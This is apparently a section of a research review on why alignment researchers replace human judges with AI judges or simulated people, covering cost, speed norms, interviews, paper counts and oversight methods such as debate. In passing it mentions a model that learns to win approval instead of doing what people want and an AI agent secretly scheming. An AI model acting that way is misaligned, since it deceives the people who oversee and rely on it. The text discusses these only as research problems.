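The cost also affects how reliable the published evidence is. In their 2017 robot experiments, Christiano and colleagues averaged five runs for each result with the synthetic oracle but did only one run with people. For two of the tasks, one of the authors gave the feedback because time was short. Human feedback was the subject of the paper, but with only one run, nobody could tell how much of those results was luck.

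### A preference for quick results

Alignment researchers advise each other to work fast. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Ethan Perez of Anthropic gives getting ideas to work quickly 70% of the weight in what he looks for in collaborators. He recommends experiments that run overnight, so that a researcher can read the results in the morning and prepare the next experiment during the day. He writes that anything longer than about 16 hours is "almost never worth it".

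Even with ten-minute batches, the live run in the delay example would take about three times that long. Sending out ten batches at once would bring it within Perez's limit, but about 64 raters would have to work through the night.

Perez also calls reinforcement learning, with or without human feedback, "generally a last resort" because it takes more time and computing power and needs more complicated code. An AI judge removes none of these drawbacks, so his advice discourages training experiments in general, not just those involving people.

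Other guides give similar advice. *How (not) to choose a research project* recommends a fast feedback loop and warns against experiments that produce only a yes-or-no answer or a single number. After weeks of work, a live comparison of two training methods can easily produce only one win rate. *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* also lists feedback loops, but after the project's impact, how clear its question is, how relevant its approach is and whether a mentor is available.

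Some researchers have given speed or cost as a reason for leaving people out, including the Google DeepMind team that used only language models to judge debates in 2024. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) likewise attributes the growing interest in AI preferences to the high cost of human labels. Other projects have still used people, such as the New York University debate project, which took nearly a year.

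In an interview about choosing projects, Perez said that he sometimes starts from a problem and sometimes from a promising result, which may come from a day's experiments or a few messages to a model. A critic commented that choosing whatever seems quick and easy produces papers that get published and discussed but that someone else would probably have written anyway. Perez replied that they might disagree about whether alignment research lacks ideas or people to carry them out. Working fast can be a good strategy if there are plenty of good ideas, because researchers can test more of them. But researchers who insist on speed will never answer questions that need slow experiments, and those may be the most important ones.

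### Interviews with alignment researchers in 2022

The most direct evidence on whether the difficulty of getting human data held researchers back comes from two recent graduates who considered founding a company to supply it. Supporters of the idea had written that if collecting good human data became less annoying compared with using more computing power, the entire field would have an incentive to do work that was more helpful for alignment.

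In 2022 the two interviewed about 15 alignment researchers, most of whom they chose because their work required human data. They asked concrete questions so that people wouldn't praise the idea in the abstract without needing the service themselves.

One researcher said their team hadn't done many projects because it couldn't get good enough human feedback. Judging code, for instance, would have required software engineers, who were too expensive. The team also used comparisons instead of the 1-to-10 ratings it would have preferred, because it didn't trust its raters to score reliably. On a recent project, the researcher had spent a month on tasks such as screening raters and adjusting their instructions. The team would have paid about three times what it was paying to get much better feedback. Several other researchers expressed similar views, though less strongly.

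One person at OpenAI estimated that data collection took about 60% of the effort of the team behind WebGPT, a model that answered questions by searching the web. The team found its labellers through Surge AI, a data company, but mostly managed them itself. It found that getting better data took more of the researchers' own time, which money alone couldn't replace. Redwood Research, an alignment organisation, found human feedback somewhat painful to work with and wasn't sure how much it would use in future. It thought most of the difficulty was inherent, since people are slower and messier than code.

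Yet no laboratory called human data a key bottleneck that it would work hard to fix. When the two asked what most held back progress, many researchers named a shortage of competent people who knew machine learning. Surge also seemed to serve its customers well, so the two decided not to start a company.

The interviews show that poor access to human feedback stopped some projects, but not how common this was. The sample was small and left out most researchers who had avoided human data from the start, whom the obstacles may have affected most. The lack of demand is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the interviewers were asking whether researchers would pay for an outside service, and a team that thinks people are inherently slow has no reason to pay a company to fix that. Finally, the interviews were mostly about ordinary data collection, not live training.

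A comment under the published findings did concern live training. Its writer asked whether anyone supplied people who worked "tightly in the loop" with a training process, rather than returning labels a few hours later. The writer blamed the difficulty of building such a system for RLHF being so little used. Better infrastructure, the comment continued, could also make debate and amplification competitive much faster. (In amplification, a person works on a hard task with many copies of an AI assistant, and a new model learns to imitate the whole team.)

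The comment was wrong about RLHF, which soon became the standard way to train assistants, using labels collected in batches. It may have been right about debate and amplification, which need people to respond to a model's latest arguments or answers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI developer using scalable oversight protocols in production, though this evidently excludes ordinary AI feedback, which Anthropic uses. But slow progress has other possible causes. For example, debate hasn't yet clearly outperformed simpler methods on the tasks that developers care about.

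### What the publication counts show

There is no good count of how many papers on alignment, preference learning or oversight use real participants, let alone how many train models on their judgements live. The closest figures come from broader or neighbouring fields.

Hawkins and Mittelstadt found new crowdsourced data in 2–3% of papers a year at NeurIPS and 2–6% at ICLR between 2018 and 2022. They excluded papers that reused existing crowdsourced datasets, which they say were much more common. McKee counted any original data from human participants and found it in 838 of 9,556 papers (8.8%) at AAAI and NeurIPS. These figures don't show whether preference researchers used human participants more or less often than other researchers did.

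A count of AI companies' safety papers doesn't settle the question either. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) classified 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest category, "enhancing human feedback", had 31 papers. But it included AI feedback and debate, so a paper could belong to it without involving any people. A critic in the online discussion of the study objected that the category was very wide.

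The best evidence of change over time comes from research on generating text, where people often evaluate finished systems. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers published between 2020 and 2025. The share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. LLM judges appeared in less than 1% of papers before 2023 but in 46% in 2025. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked an LLM judge against people, about a third of those that used one.

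*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) screened 9,172 language-processing papers from 2023 to 2025. The table adds up its conference figures for papers on generating longer texts, leaving out translation and code.

| Year | Papers on longer texts | With human evaluation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 731 | 446 | 61% |
| 2024 | 871 | 573 | 66% |
| 2025 | 2,018 | 872 | 43% |

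The number of language research papers with human evaluation nearly doubled in two years, but most of the growth came from papers without it, whose number quadrupled from 285 to 1,146. Some of the new papers may concern tasks that need human evaluation less, since the share of all papers that dealt with longer texts rose from about a third to a half in 2025.

The timing suggests that the obstacles can't be the whole explanation. Human evaluation was already slow and expensive in 2020, when about half the papers on text generation used it. The obstacles gave researchers a reason to replace it, but they had no cheap alternative that could read text until language models became good enough after 2022.

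Research on explainable AI, which tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable, shows that papers can leave people out even when a study wouldn't need a live loop. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability, of which only 128 (0.7%) included a human study. The share is probably higher among papers that claim to help people understand AI, because many papers with these keywords make no such claim. Still, so few included a human study that researchers' habits and training probably matter too, along with cost.

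An automated survey of papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2026 classified 164 as scalable oversight. It used only titles and abstracts, so it didn't record who did the judging. One person could get a better count for oversight research by checking each paper for ten minutes, or about 27 hours in total, and noting whether the judges were people, whether they judged during training or afterwards, and whether the model learned from their judgments. This count would still miss the many safety papers that never appear at these conferences and every project that researchers abandoned.

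### When a preference for cheap research becomes a bias

Even a perfect count couldn't show that researchers work too much on methods tested without people, because they can legitimately consider cost when choosing projects. Suppose a study with people costs ten times as much as a simulated one, and the team learns three times as much from it. The team would learn more by spending the same money on ten simulated studies, so that choice would be reasonable.

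That calculation assumes that each of the ten studies adds new information. If they all use the same AI judge and it has a blind spot, the tenth study may add very little to the first. Also, if a human study shows that a popular AI judge is unreliable, every team that uses the judge benefits, but only one team pays for the study. For both reasons, researchers probably do fewer human studies than would be best for the field, but nobody has measured the shortfall.

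### Other reasons for replacing people

**AI judges may give better answers.** Human labels are a poor standard when people have no settled opinion, and Ghafouri and colleagues think people often have none on the judgements about values that matter most for alignment. A researcher might therefore prefer an AI judge even if human answers were free and instant.

Matched experiments with real and simulated people can test whether the simulated people are a good enough substitute. *PRISM-X* (2026) does this for models adapted to individual users. People talked to four models and ranked them. GPT-4o then simulated each person, using details about their background and values, and ranked the models under two conditions: from the person's own conversations, and after holding new conversations with all four models.

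If simulated and real people usually lead to the same conclusions about which method is best, researchers lose little by using simulated ones. However, this would explain their choice only if they knew it at the time. About two-thirds of the 2025 text-generation papers that used an LLM judge didn't check it against people. Some researchers may have relied on earlier checks by others, but convenience probably played a part.

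**People may be unable to judge the hardest outputs.** Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, in *Human-AI Complementarity*, say people find it increasingly hard to verify what AI systems produce. Breaking a task into smaller questions may not solve this. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that current oversight protocols assume one person can judge each part clearly and correctly. Experts may well disagree, for example, about how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI agent is scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims).

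Yang and Feldhus's team found that human evaluation has also declined for summaries and dialogue, which people can often judge. If researchers had replaced people mainly because the hardest tasks were too difficult for them to judge, they would have kept people on tasks like these. The decline fits better with cost or convenience, although these texts have become harder to judge too. On the hardest tasks, the two explanations are difficult to separate, because the judgements that people find hard also take the longest and need the most expensive experts.

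Difficulty is a weak reason for leaving people out of oversight experiments, because the experiments are meant to test whether help from AI systems makes up for that difficulty.

**Other problems may have been a better use of safety researchers' time.** In one online discussion, a participant suggested that big AI companies would use human feedback by default because they want their products to follow instructions. Safety researchers could then leave that work to the companies and study problems that human feedback won't solve, such as a model that learns to win approval instead of doing what people want. The participant offered this as a possible argument, not a settled opinion.

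In another discussion, a participant gave three reasons why safety researchers had worked on human feedback. It seemed better than training AI systems only on automatic rewards, it had to work well before anyone could test methods like debate, and it provided a realistic baseline for judging other methods. The participant guessed that safety researchers shouldn't spend much more time refining plain human feedback, but still saw value in methods that help people judge.

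Companies had strong incentives to develop human feedback methods. Delaney and colleagues note that RLHF makes models more useful and less likely to offend customers, whereas debate and amplification are not yet developed enough to improve current products.

This explanation predicts that safety researchers would leave preference learning for other subjects, and many have gone into interpretability, the study of how models work internally. But it doesn't explain why those who still study preferences and oversight so often use simulated people. To separate the two groups, someone could ask researchers who stopped working on human feedback what they did next, and whether they would have stayed if good human data had been easy to get.

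**Developers needed methods that scale.** People can't read everything AI systems write, however much a developer pays them. In *Scaling Up AI Alignment*, Singh (2026) describes human feedback as limited and hard to elicit, and suggests extending it with written rubrics or computer models of human decision-making. Anthropic gave the need to supervise more capable systems as one reason for Constitutional AI.

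A large company that can afford 20,000 human judgements for an experiment still can't afford to have people supervise billions of outputs. If a developer uses an AI judge because of this scale, it should still pay for a modest number of human judgements to check the judge, because a biased judge does more damage the more widely it is used. If developers could easily afford such checks and still skipped them, scale wouldn't be a good explanation for their choice of method. Developers publish too little about their internal checks for outsiders to tell whether this happened.

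**Machine learning researchers may lack the skills to run human studies.** Recruiting participants, writing neutral questions and working out how many people a study needs are routine in psychology but not in machine learning. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* called for collaboration between the two fields in 2019. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, still makes a similar case, and Geoffrey Irving is an author of both papers. If skills are the main constraint, teams that include a psychologist should run more human studies than other teams with the same budget.

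### A test with free human judges

A funder could test several of these explanations at once by giving a random half of the research teams it supports free access to trained human judges who answer within minutes, then comparing what the two groups studied. If the teams with this access ran many more human studies, cost and delay had been holding them back. If most of them still chose AI judges, quality, scale or lack of skill would be better explanations. The funder could also give some teams help from experienced social scientists to see whether skills made a difference.

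Such an experiment would need a funder that already wants human studies. The UK's AI Security Institute might be one, since it lists running scalable oversight protocols with people among the research problems it wants solved. One of its reasons is that people can stand in for language models that aren't yet capable enough to carry out a protocol, whereas models usually stand in for people. This reason will become less relevant as models improve, but researchers will still need human judges to find out how people judge.

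For now, the history of individual methods is the best guide. OpenAI's move from live to batched labels after 2019 is the clearest case of practical obstacles changing a method, although the new method still learned from human choices. Debate is also a fairly good example, because researchers replaced human judges partly to save money and time, so nobody knows how people would cope with a debater trained on their own verdicts. AI feedback is a weaker example, because Anthropic had crowdworkers available and some of its reasons for replacing their labels would have applied even if those labels had been free.
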